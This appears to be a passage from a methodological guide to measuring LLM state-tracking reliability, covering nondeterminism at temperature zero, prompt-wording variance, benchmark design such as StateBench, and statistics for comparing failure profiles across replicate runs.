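*GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. When the software made the calculation independent of the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that distinct outputs made up about 24% of repeated runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

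Different text often contains the same answer, so these figures exaggerate the effect on scores. Scores can still vary considerably. Atil and colleagues, whose results *PromptResponse* (2026) summarises, tested five models on eight tasks under supposedly deterministic settings and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. *M-GATE* (2026) puts the usual change at a few points and says it is largest for reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning. It has much less room to grow in one line of output. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, and GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature.

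The size of the problem also depends on the model's token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these on several kinds of hardware. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. An undo item is therefore most likely to flip when the model gives two values similar probabilities.

Temperature zero can be a reasonable choice because it greatly reduces the variation between runs, though it doesn't remove it. *M-GATE* uses it for translation for this reason, and it also suits a tester looking for a bug in a scoring script.

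Miller advises against running at temperature zero to make scores more precise, and his example is convincing. Suppose a test has true-or-false items, and the model's chance of success on them is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At the normal temperature, the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always passes the items on which its chance was above one half and always fails the rest. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance rises to 1/4, which equals the old total. A single run is therefore no more precise than before, and repeating it can no longer improve precision.

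Temperature can also change the score. If the items' chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average score is 67% at the normal temperature. Three quarters of the items have a chance above one half, so the score at temperature zero is 75%. Both scores are correct, but they describe the model under different conditions, so the undo claim should specify the temperature, the output limit and the reasoning setting.

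Three identical failures at temperature zero count as roughly one observation of one item, so the interval of 0 to 71% for 0/3 doesn't apply to them. That interval requires three fresh items, or three independent samples of one item if the claim is only about that item.

Sometimes three identical responses come from a single run. In Anand's study, language models graded answers, and each grader was supposed to judge every answer three times. The service that passed on the requests had stored the first replies and returned them again, so 99.8% of the repeated sets were identical to the last character and the graders appeared perfectly consistent. Anand discovered the problem because the log recorded an identifier for each response, and the repeats had the same one.

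## Changing the wording while keeping the operations

The replication plan is to present the same items in five wordings to test whether the sentence "Undo the last change" misleads the model. Fresh items can't test this because they all contain that sentence.

### One program, several texts

The tester first writes each item as an abstract program, a list of operations without any wording. The undo item used in the controls starts with red 4, blue 9 and green 2, then applies SET blue 3, SET blue 8, UNDO and SET green 5. The reference program computes the answer (red 4, blue 3, green 5) from this list, and templates turn the list into text.

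| Wording | Text |
|---|---|
| Command list | Red is 4, blue is 9, green is 2. Set blue to 3. Set blue to 8. Undo the last change. Set green to 5. |
| Story | The red card reads 4, the blue card 9 and the green card 2. Maya changes the blue card to 3, and later to 8. She decides that the latest change was a mistake and puts the card back to what it read just before. Then she changes the green card to 5. |
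| Code | red = 4; blue = 9; green = 2; set(blue, 3); set(blue, 8); undo(); set(green, 5) |

All three prompts end with the same request for the final values on one line, and they share an output limit and a scoring script. If any of these varied, it could cause a difference in scores that looked like an effect of the wording.

The story is the easiest version to write incorrectly. If Maya "puts the card back to 3", the text states the answer and the undo becomes an overwrite. If she puts it back to "what it used to say", 9 would also be a reasonable answer. The version in the table avoids both problems, but it explains what undoing means, while the command list only uses the word. If the model passes the story and fails the command list, it probably misinterpreted the word "undo".

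The tester can check a rendering by having someone who hasn't seen the abstract program turn the text back into a list of operations, then comparing that list with the program. A script can do this for every command list, and a person can check a sample of the stories.

Translating the text back would have exposed an error in the integer-code example that Petty and colleagues print in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. The printed answers fit their diagram of the abstract item, but the text gives b and c different starting values.

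Every item then appears in every wording, including the items for the nine comparison operations. Suppose the model's true success rate on undo is 70% in all five wordings, and each wording has 30 undo items. If each wording uses different items, the best and worst scores will differ by about 20 points on average by chance alone. If all five use the same 30 items, hard items lower all the scores together, and the average difference falls to about 11 points (assuming, as before, that 70% of the variance lies between items).

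### Choosing the wordings

Testers need rules for choosing the new wordings. If they keep writing new ones until the model succeeds on one, they can make almost any failure look like a prompt artifact. They can also make almost any artifact look like a stable weakness by testing only five near-copies of the original.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. This suits the battery because it separates changes of wording from changes of protocol. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, wrote 37 variants of a question about gambling that rephrased the same information and 31 that added a sentence, such as one saying that a financial advisor would review the answer. Only the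 rephrasings would count as new wordings of an undo item.

For the battery, two or three people could each write several templates without seeing any of the model's replies. The tester discards templates that fail the translation check and picks four at random from the rest to use alongside the original. After that, the tester can exclude a wording only if its positive control fails.

The templates should also differ substantially, because success in two formats may not extend to a third. Lee trained small components to read state changes out of language models whose own weights stayed fixed. With one model, the system, trained on both integer code and spreadsheets, got the final state exactly right on 576 of 576 items in integer code and 575 of 576 in spreadsheet form. In a separate test with a smaller model, Lee trained the component on two formats that did not include spreadsheets, and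 it got no final state exactly right when tested on spreadsheets.

### StateBench: four levels from one source

StateBench, by Petty and colleagues, is the closest published example of this procedure. It varies the operations and the wording separately, so a tester can test how much each affects the score.

Its four levels come from a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which shows that any system with finitely many states can be broken into simple parts, roughly as a whole number can be factored into primes. The easiest level, called r-trivial, needs only switches that can be set once. The aperiodic level needs memory cells that can be overwritten, the soluble level also needs counters that wrap around, and the general finite level allows arbitrary shuffling.

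Petty and colleagues generate a general finite item first and derive the other three from it. Suppose a is 3, b is 8, a temporary variable t is 0, and numbers wrap around at 100. Swapping a and b takes three assignments, which change as follows:

| Level | First assignment | Second assignment | Third assignment | Final a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General finite | t becomes a | a becomes b | b becomes t | 8 and 3 |
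| Soluble | t becomes t + 3 | a becomes a + 5 | b becomes b + 95 | 8 and 3 |
| Aperiodic | t becomes 3 | a becomes 8 | b becomes 3 | 8 and 3 |
| R-trivial | t becomes 0 | a becomes 3 | b becomes 8 | 3 and 8 |

The four versions have the same number of variables and assignments, in the same positions. Their median lengths are also similar, between 1,160 and 1,340 tokens. The items in the invented battery aren't matched in this way, so an undo item might be harder than an overwrite item only because it contains awkward numbers.

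The levels still differ greatly in how many steps affect the answer. In an aperiodic item, only the last assignment to each variable does. With at most 16 variables and the temporary one, that makes at most 17 relevant assignments, even in an item with 1,000. In a typical soluble or general finite item, about three quarters of the steps can affect the answer. A model that handles 99.9% of relevant steps correctly would get 98% of items with 17 such steps right, but only 47% of items with 750. Part of the gap between levels could therefore come from errors adding up over more relevant steps, rather than from any special difficulty with swaps.

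Petty and colleagues also trained models from scratch, on items with 8 to 256 assignments. Transformers did not fully learn the general finite level even at those lengths. Gated DeltaNet models, which update a running memory as they read, learned all four levels and stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments on the three easier ones. Unfamiliar wording probably doesn't explain the transformers' failure, because these models had trained on the task.

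### Six formats, and a choice of the best

Each StateBench item comes as integer code, spreadsheet instructions, cubes to paint, people moving between rooms, status lights changing colour, or magic numbers hidden in an essay. The magic-number version imitates RULER, a test of long-context reading.

Pretrained models scored much higher on the magic-number version, which uses the RULER format, than on the spreadsheet version of the same sequences. The gap was largest for the small models on the easiest level, where they were near-perfect in the RULER format and near chance in the spreadsheet format. Models with 7 billion parameters also stayed accurate on longer sequences in the RULER format than in the spreadsheet format. The RULER format may be easier because similar text could have been in the training data.

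The two formats also aren't fully equivalent. The RULER version introduces a value with "One of the special magic numbers for hollow is" and later gives hollow another value with the same phrase, so a careful reader could conclude that hollow now has two magic numbers. "Enter 38 in cell A1" clearly replaces whatever the cell held before. The ambiguity doesn't matter on the easiest level, where the value never changes, but from the aperiodic level upwards the reader has to guess that the new number replaces the old one.

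For their main graph of pretrained models, Petty and colleagues plotted each model's highest score in any of the six formats. In this graph, the 7-billion-parameter models reach only about 90% on aperiodic items, and every model is at chance on general finite items at every length. (The models chose among five possible final states, so chance is 20%.)

Plotting the best format makes the failures more convincing and the successes less so. If a model scores no better than chance in its best format, a poor choice among the six can't explain the failure. The 90% on aperiodic items is the model's score in a favourable format, so someone using the same model to follow spreadsheet instructions should expect a lower score.

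### The frontier models

The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and asked them to write out the final state instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic levels. As the input grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, their accuracy on soluble and general finite items fell to what the researchers call chance, which is close to zero when there are no options to choose from.

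Petty and colleagues don't report which format the frontier models received, or whether they varied it, so the results can't show how sensitive these models are to wording. The same models succeeded on the easier levels, which provides a partial control. If those items used the same format, the models could process long inputs in it. But the harder levels contain types of sentence that the easier ones lack, such as "Copy the current contents of cell B1 into scratch cell", and a model could misinterpret those.

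The output limit is another possible cause. Lee tested Opus 5.5 on soluble items of 32,000 tokens with the benchmark's own prompt and answer reader, and every failure was a cut-off reply. When Opus wrote a program to solve the items, it got 30 of 30 right. The difference between levels is well supported, but the length at which a frontier model starts to fail depends on what it is allowed to write.

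### What the mean, the worst and the best wording each claim

Suppose the model scores 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 90% on undo items in five wordings. The mean, 52%, estimates its success rate in a wording drawn at random from the same source, although the one high score pulls it above the other four. The worst score, 35%, matters to anyone who can't control how users phrase their requests. The best, 90%, shows that the model can undo changes with a suitable prompt. Reporting only the best score would hide a serious weakness, while a tester who looked only at the worst could wrongly conclude that the model can't undo anything.

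The gap between the best and worst scores also grows as the tester adds wordings, even if wording has no effect, because there are more chances for a lucky or unlucky score. To make results comparable, the tester should report every score and the number of wordings. With many templates, percentiles are more informative than the best and worst scores. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) describes PromptEval, a method that estimates these percentiles for 100 templates with about as many model calls as two ordinary evaluations. It saves calls by using results from some prompts and items to predict others.

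A convincing score of 90% in one fair wording refutes the claim "the model cannot undo", whatever the mean, so the best wording matters most for that claim. The narrower claim in the plan compares undo with nine other operations in each wording. It could still hold for most wordings, but only if the gap between undo and the other operations also appears in four of the five.

### Comparing wordings with reruns

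A score difference between two wordings means little until the tester knows how much the score changes when the wording stays the same. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) measured both kinds of variation in models that score progress on a task from images and an instruction, repeating 300 combinations ten times each. Scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeats of one instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases of it, so random variation between calls can't account for the difference.

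Identical reruns can make a wording effect harder to notice. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from the same data using two similar prompts. Each prompt gave very stable results, but the results differed between prompts. A tester who had used only one prompt would have had good reason to trust the selection. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the models may have been correctly following two different instructions.

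The spread in scores between wordings includes some rerun noise, which the tester should subtract as a variance. If the scores for five wordings have a standard deviation of 6 points, and rerun noise alone would produce 4, the wording effect has a standard deviation of about √(36 − 16) = 4.5 points. Too few items can make the comparison useless. With three items and four samples of each, each wording's score depends on 12 replies. If every reply has a 50% chance of being correct, the best of 25 wordings will score about 28 points too high by luck.

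Mikaelson and colleagues at Rethink Priorities call the two kinds of consistency sampling stability and perturbation stability. They asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble that paid 20 or nothing with equal probability. They then estimated the sure amount at which each model would switch from the gamble. The less that estimate varied, the more stable the model.

| Model | Standard deviation over reruns | Range over rephrasings | Difference between showing amounts together and separately |
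|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 1.459 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |

Mikaelson and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the others, but their figures show the opposite. The mistake is easy to make because high values on the measure called "stability" indicate instability.

The columns also measure spread differently. The rephrasing figure is the range over the middle 80% of the variants, which is normally wider than a standard deviation. If each estimate had random error of 0.312, that range would be about 0.8 even if the rephrasings had no effect, close to the reported 0.860. Such error would typically make two presentations differ by only about 0.35, so the difference of 1.459 is much better evidence that presentation affected Opus.

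### How much does wording matter?

Researchers disagree about how much a prompt's wording affects accuracy, partly because they have changed different things and scored the replies differently. The most famous figure is from 2023, when Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 points.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, found large effects in newer models when they changed only the character separating worked examples in the prompt. Across the 30 characters they tried, the gap between the best and worst MMLU scores was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B still varied by 16 points.

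GPT-4o had the largest difference, 46 points, but much of it came from its score of 33% when question marks separated the examples, against an average of 69%. That score accounts for more than half the variance across the 30 separators. Without it, the standard deviation falls from about 9 points to 6. The remaining variation still matters for a leaderboard, but it is much smaller than 46 points.

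Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method ignores the written reply and checks which of the listed answers the model assigns the highest probability. With this method, Gemma-2's scores on the science questions of ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged whether the written replies were correct.

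On MATH, a script that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions worked as well as a judge. The average correlation between model rankings under different templates was already 0.96 without the judge. People who checked a sample of answers largely agreed with the judge, so leniency in judging probably doesn't explain the stable rankings.

Both studies tested Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge. Hua and colleagues measured averages of 90% and 83% with the judge, while Su and colleagues measured 61% and 44%, and only 70% and 48% with the best separators. Something in Su and colleagues' setup lowered the scores with every separator. The prompts also differed, so scoring may not be the whole reason, but their results can't show how much separators affect whether the model knows the answer.

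Hua and colleagues' checks also show that a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. People judged the replies to 300 questions under all 12 templates. At least one template changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions, and the figure for MATH was 32%. These changes mostly cancelled out in the total, but they would matter in a battery with one item per operation, where a single change turns a pass into a failure.

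Messing's analysis of MMLU shows that one faulty prompt can greatly exaggerate the effect of wording. Across four comparable wordings, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording contributed 2.7% of the variance in the overall score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many replies were cut off at the length limit. Including it and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded it because it no longer required the same kind of answer.

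### Which findings apply to state operations

Hua and colleagues' warning about scoring applies directly to the battery, because a strict script can reject the right final state if a story prompt leads the model to reply in a sentence. It is less clear that their reassuring result also applies, because most of their questions required knowledge or ordinary reading. A small change of wording rarely affects the knowledge a question requires, but it can change which value the model has to find in an undo item.

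The closest test by Su and colleagues asked models to look up a key in a list and return its value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95% depending on the separator. The model also attended more strongly to the right key with a line break than with a space, which suggests that it had difficulty finding the entry and that the low accuracy was not just a scoring error. State tracking requires similar lookups, so at least one of the five wordings should put each operation on its own line and another should run them together.

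The battery has no answer options, so the effect of moving them is irrelevant to it. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of change by the share of variants on which a model gave its most common answer. Paraphrases scored 0.913, layout changes 0.808 and option order 0.407. On questions with a correct answer, option order still scored only 0.485. This score can't be lower than the model's accuracy, so the models must have answered fewer than half of these questions correctly, unless the script compared letters instead of the answers they stood for. In that case, a model that was always right would look inconsistent whenever the correct option moved. Kamal and colleagues explain how they handled replaced labels, but are less clear about moved options.

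More usefully here, they also found that answers to factual questions were more consistent than answers about opinions, at 0.849 against 0.787 averaged over all the changes. State operations count as factual questions because each item has one correct answer. Mikaelson and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why that might help. Newer models may be more stable because they calculate the gamble's expected value, which doesn't depend on how the question is worded. But those frontier models ran with their usual reasoning settings, and the battery switches reasoning off. Their stable answers to the gamble are therefore weak evidence that a model will undo changes equally well in every wording.

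StateBench, the most relevant evidence, suggests that format has large effects, at least in pretrained models that have not been trained to follow instructions. It is unclear whether frontier models show the same effects.

### Adding wordings to the variance formula

The earlier formula for the error in a score had one term for items and another for repeated samples. Messing's framework adds wordings. For I items, each in W wordings with R samples per combination, and leaving out Messing's terms for temperature and for the choice of model, the score has

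error variance = between-item variance / I + wording variance / W + item-by-wording variance / (I × W) + within-item variance / (I × W × R)

The wording variance measures how much wordings differ in average difficulty. The item-by-wording variance covers cases where a wording makes one item harder and another easier, like the changes that cancelled out in Hua and colleagues' results.

With an average success rate of 70%, the total variance is 0.21, as before. Suppose 0.130 of this is between items, 0.005 between wordings and 0.030 in the item-by-wording term, which leaves 0.045 for repeated samples. The wording variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so it is not negligible.

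| Design | Samples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 items, one wording | 60 | 0.092 |
| 300 items, one wording | 300 | 0.075 |
| Unlimited items, one wording | – | 0.071 |
| 60 items, 12 in each of five wordings | 60 | 0.066 |
| 60 items, all in five wordings | 300 | 0.058 |

Splitting 60 items among five wordings gives a more precise estimate than using 300 items in one wording, because the error can't fall below 7 points when all the items share the same wording. Splitting the items is therefore the best design for estimating the average undo score. However, the plan also requires a verdict for each wording, and 12 items per wording are too few for that, so it uses every item in all five.

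Ignoring the wording term can make a large test look more reliable than it is. Messing used language models to judge 4,676 pairs of chatbot replies, then checked whether ordinary 95% intervals from one prompt and one judge contained the average over five prompts and three judges. With 100 pairs, they did so reasonably often. With 2,000, they did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result for one particular prompt and judge.

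For the undo claim, the relevant variance is smaller than the formula implies. If a story lowers the score on every operation by 10 points, the undo score and the comparison level both fall by 10, and the gap between them stays the same. The gap changes only if the wording affects undo differently from the other nine operations, for example by using the word "undo" ambiguously.

Five wordings are also too few to measure the wording variance well. If the tester estimates a standard deviation of 7 points from five wordings, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 4 to 20 points. The tester can drop the wording term and limit the claim to these five wordings. To generalise to other wordings, the tester needs more templates, preferably written by people who haven't seen the first five.

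## Comparing failure profiles between replicates

Two runs of the invented battery can both pass nine of twelve operations without sharing any failures. The first might fail swap, undo and restore, while the second might fail increment, copy and rename. A tester who compared only the totals would think the result had replicated, even though the second run doesn't support the idea that the model loses old values. That idea is about which operations fail, so the second run has to reproduce the list of failures.

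A total can also change while the claim survives, if every operation improves by the same amount.

### How many shared failures chance produces

If each run fails three of the 12 operations at random, an operation that failed in the first run has a 3 in 12 chance of failing in the second, so the runs share 0.75 failures on average. Of the 220 possible sets of three failures, 27 share two with the first run (three ways to choose the matching pair, times nine ways to choose the other failure), and one shares all three. The chance of sharing at least two is 28/220, or 0.127.

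| Shared failures | Probability by chance | Agreement | Kappa | Jaccard, failed sets | Jaccard, passed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 49% | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The chance of an exact match given earlier, about 1 in 850, is lower because it includes the chance that the second run has exactly three failures.)

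Agreement is the share of operations with the same result in both runs. Its weakness is that two unrelated runs agree often if most operations pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the second run fails swap, undo and rename. Two operations fail in both runs and eight pass in both, so the observed agreement is 10/12, or 0.833. Each run fails a quarter of the operations, so two unrelated runs would both fail a given operation with probability 0.25 × 0.25 and both pass it with probability 0.75 × 0.75. These sum to an expected agreement of 0.625, so kappa is (0.833 − 0.625) / 0.375 = 0.56. Kappa is 1 when the runs agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

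By chance alone, one pair of runs in eight would have a kappa of 0.56 or higher. With twelve results per run, only a complete match is strong evidence against chance.

### When nearly everything passes

The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number that belong to either. The tester can calculate it for the failures or for the passes, but a claim about failures should be based on the failures' overlap. The two figures can differ greatly for a strong model. If two runs of the same 100 items have two failures each and none in common, the passed sets have an overlap of 0.96 and the failed sets have an overlap of 0.

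Kappa is also hard to use here because a single item can change it so much. In the same example, it is −0.02 if the runs share no failures, 0.49 if they share one, and 1 if they share both. If every item fails in both runs, or every item passes, the expected agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined. Kappa would probably have been undefined for a rerun of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 60 truncated replies.

Rank correlation compares the order of the operations by success rate, so it needs several items per operation. With one pass or fail per operation and the same number of failures in both runs, it equals kappa. Suppose the true success rate is 60% for undo and 97% for each of the other eleven operations. With 30 items each, undo will come last in nearly every replicate, but chance will decide the order of the rest. Leaving ties aside, Spearman's rank correlation between two such replicates averages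 only 0.23, so a reader could mistake a highly repeatable weakness for noise. The ordinary correlation between the scores averages almost 0.9, but only because undo is so far below the other eleven.

The safest choice is to publish the number of items that passed in both runs, failed in both, failed only in the first, and failed only in the second, because a reader can calculate agreement, kappa and both Jaccard overlaps from these four counts.

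### Equal totals in published tests

Researchers have measured this kind of stability mainly in agents. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on single parts of web pages, such as sliders, date pickers and tables. They ran 278 tasks twice with the same settings. GPT-5 mini, which saw only screenshots and clicked at coordinates, passed 52.5% of the tasks in each run, but 48 tasks (17.3%) changed outcome, 24 from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

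The totals were identical, so they did not show that one task in six had changed outcome between replicates. If every task had been equally hard for the model, about half would have changed, so most of its failures were stable.

The first three figures in each row below come from ComponentBench, and the last two follow from them.

| Model and interface | Mean pass rate | Same outcome in both runs | Jaccard, passed sets | Jaccard, failed sets | Kappa |
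|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, browser tools | 95.1% | 97.5% | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, screenshots | 87.4% | 90.6% | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, screenshots | 77.0% | 86.3% | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini, screenshots | 52.5% | 82.7% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

GPT-5 mini has the lowest agreement in this table, but a higher kappa than Gemini 3 Flash with screenshots. When 87% of tasks pass, two unrelated runs would agree on 78% of them, so 90.6% agreement is only about 13 points above chance. The overlap between passed sets can be high even when the runs fail different tasks. In the top row it is 0.97, but ten tasks failed in both runs and seven failed in only one. Any account of what this agent can't do has to come from those 17 tasks.

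In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) ran 16 systems three times on 555 customer-service jobs, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and updates business records. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 jobs in each of the second and third rounds, but 30 jobs changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass between those rounds. Kappa for the two rounds is 0.77.

The first round looks different from the other two. Gemini passed 465 jobs in both later rounds and 434 in all three, so 31 jobs failed only in the first round. At most 15 failed only in the second, and at most 15 only in the third. Such an uneven split would be unlikely if the three rounds were interchangeable. Something may have changed after the first round, such as the service that ran the model or the behaviour of the simulated customer.

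Equal totals do not by themselves show that two failure profiles differ. GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B tied at 357 passes in the first round, and Banerjee and colleagues cite them as an example of one score hiding two failure profiles. Nano passed 77 of 95 retail jobs and 40 of 125 customer-support jobs, while Nemotron passed 70 and 52. Across all nine business areas, the two systems differ about as much as two independent samples from the same profile would. A better test would use the three rounds to check whether the systems differ from each other more than each differs from itself from round to round.

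The mean and spread of replicate scores can provide indirect evidence about the failure profile. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra with five random seeds on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. It scored 90.8%, give or take 1.8 points, which is less than the 2 points each task is worth. If every task had the same 91% chance of success, the scores would typically vary by about 4 points. The smaller spread suggests that most tasks had the same outcome in every run. This is weak evidence, because five runs give a poor estimate of spread and the score includes partial credit, which also reduces variation. Only per-task results can show whether the same tasks failed each time.

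These agent tasks are close to state operations, since many of them require the right final state after a series of changes, but an agent's surroundings can also change between runs. In one earlier run of CRM-Agent-Bench, the simulated customer made up a PIN that was not in its instructions, and the agent submitted it 18 times. An item in the invented battery is a fixed text, so a flip can only come from the model or the service running it. The agent figures show that totals can be equal even when many tasks flip, but they can't be used to predict how many undo items will flip.

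### Agreement without a weak operation

If two runs agree well beyond chance, something stable is causing the failures. As with any exact rerun, the cause could be the wording, a few hard items or the scoring script instead of the operation.

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agreement between runs came almost entirely from shared failure. The researchers restarted agents from 12 saved points where an earlier attempt had failed. The agent could retry, verify the work so far, or hand over to a replacement. The researchers compared separate runs to see whether the same action, or the same group of tied actions, came out best. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the runs agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. In every pair of runs that agreed, all three actions had failed, so they tied for best at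 zero.

Chance alone could produce this much agreement. If every run had a 92% chance of failing with all three actions, regardless of the starting point, two runs would both fail this way 85% of the time.

Across the three models tested, 487 of 864 attempts failed because the model did not follow the answer protocol, and only 364 reached the checking program. The agreement therefore also partly measured how consistently the models broke the format.

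Xu and colleagues also prove that a record of which action wins can't show how good the winner is. Two actions with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of wins and ties as two with rates of 20% and 10%. So if undo comes last in every replicate of the battery, the model may usually undo correctly or almost never do so. The tester has to report the success rates as well as the order.

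Even a high kappa can reflect something other than the operations. In another part of the same study, Qwen3-8B tried three recovery actions in each of 48 situations, twice. The appendix lists all the outcomes.

| | Second attempt failed | Second attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt failed | 49 | 4 |
| First attempt succeeded | 6 | 85 |

The first and second attempts agreed on 134 of 144 pairs, or 0.931. The first attempts failed 53 times and the second attempts 55 times, so the agreement expected by chance is (53 × 55 + 91 × 89) / 144², or 0.531. Kappa is (0.931 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) = 0.85, higher than any value in the ComponentBench table above.

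In 15 of the 48 situations every action failed both times, and in 26 every action succeeded both times. These 41 situations account for 123 of the 134 agreements, so the high kappa mostly shows that some situations were too hard for this model and others were easy. It doesn't show that one recovery action is worse than another. Their success rates were nearly equal, at 64%, 60% and 64%.

The same could happen in the battery. If items with awkward numbers fail under every operation, an exact rerun will have a high kappa across items even if undo is no harder than overwrite. A high kappa shows that the failures repeat, but the tester still has to check whether they are concentrated in undo.

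### The same profile on fresh items in a new wording

Changing both the items and the wording makes the test much stronger. If the same operations still score lowest, the original items and wording cannot explain the match. The plan varies the output limit and the scoring script separately.

Fresh items have no matching items in the original run, so the tester compares success rates by operation instead of using item-level kappa or Jaccard overlap. If all twelve operations were equally hard, swap, undo and restore would have a 1 in 220 chance of getting the three lowest scores again, ignoring ties. If only two of them did, the evidence would be much weaker, because at least two would repeat by chance 12.7% of the time.

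The tester should include all twelve operations, not just the suspect ones, to account for regression to the mean and to see whether other operations now fail instead.

### Comparing the wrong answers

The model can fail the same operation in two replicates for different reasons. It might ignore "undo" in one wording, and in another carry it out but return a value that is too old. Both count as failures, so their profiles look the same. The tester can distinguish them by also recording the type of error in each reply.

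Items can be written so that different errors usually lead to different answers. Suppose red, blue and green start at 4, 9 and 2, and the instructions are to set blue to 3, then to 8, then to 6, and then undo the last change. The right answer is 4, 8, 2.

| Reply | Likely error |
|---|---|
| 4, 6, 2 | Skipped step: the model ignored the undo |
| 4, 9, 2 | Stale value: the model went back to the starting value |
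| 8, 6, 2 | Wrong target: the model put the restored value in red |
| 4, 3, 2 | Either a stale value or a skipped overwrite |

This item has three overwrites because with only two, as in the item used for the controls, skipping either one would also bring back the starting value. The tester then couldn't distinguish a skipped step from a stale value. Even with three, the last reply in the table is still ambiguous, and the tester should record it as such.

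Suppose a model scores 18 out of 30 on undo in each of two wordings. If 10 of the 12 errors are stale values both times, the replicates support the claim that the model retrieves values that are too old. If 10 are skipped steps in the first wording and 10 are stale values in the second, the equal scores may be a coincidence. The first wording may not have made clear that "undo" was an instruction.

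Getting the same wrong answer to an item twice is also more informative than just failing it twice. If a wrong reply were equally likely to give blue any of the nine other digits, two wrong replies would match one time in nine. More frequent matches point to a systematic cause, though it could still be a misreading of the instruction or an error in the answer key.

A script can sort most replies if, before looking at the results, the tester lists the answer each error would produce. A person can sort the rest without knowing which wording or replicate they came from, and a second person can check a sample. Some errors won't fit the list. In CRM-Agent-Bench, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout correctly and later processed it again, which left the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The battery's categories should include repeated steps like this one.

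Coding rules can shape the results. Banerjee and colleagues gave each failed job one main label and put errors in the agent's actions first in the order of priority. Action errors were the largest category for all 16 systems. Every system also failed the check on the details of its actions in roughly 46 jobs or more, but at most 14 jobs received that label because most of those failures were labeled as action errors instead. Counting every error in a reply avoids this, although the counts then add up to more than the number of failures.

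Guan and colleagues used a program to label 8,864 failed attempts. The program gave each failure a default label based on the type of task, so failures on sliders counted as errors of fine adjustment unless the record suggested otherwise. This is reasonable for a first pass, but it partly builds in the conclusion that sliders cause adjustment errors. A battery that labelled every failed undo as a stale value by default would have the same flaw.

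The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 try to refute their explanations of 20 failures, which led them to change five labels. In one of the 20 cases, an agent had to reorder cards on a board, misread the target order, and spent all 20 steps reporting that the board was already correct. The misreading caused what looks in the record like an agent stuck in a loop. Based on five changes in 20, such a review could plausibly change anywhere from 9% to 49% of labels.

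If the protocol allows written steps, the tester can look for errors in passes as well as failures. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports labels for every step of 3,718 attempts at tasks in phone apps: on the path, making no progress, leaving the path or returning to it. Models assigned the labels, and people checked a 10% sample without seeing the models' labels. Of the successful attempts, 51% contained a detour or a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest score for recovering from detours, possibly because a strong agent leaves the path only in the hardest places.

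The model answers in one line in the battery's main protocol, so the tester can't see mistakes the model corrected before answering. Two replicates may pass the same items even though the model reached the answers differently.

### How noise limits the correlation

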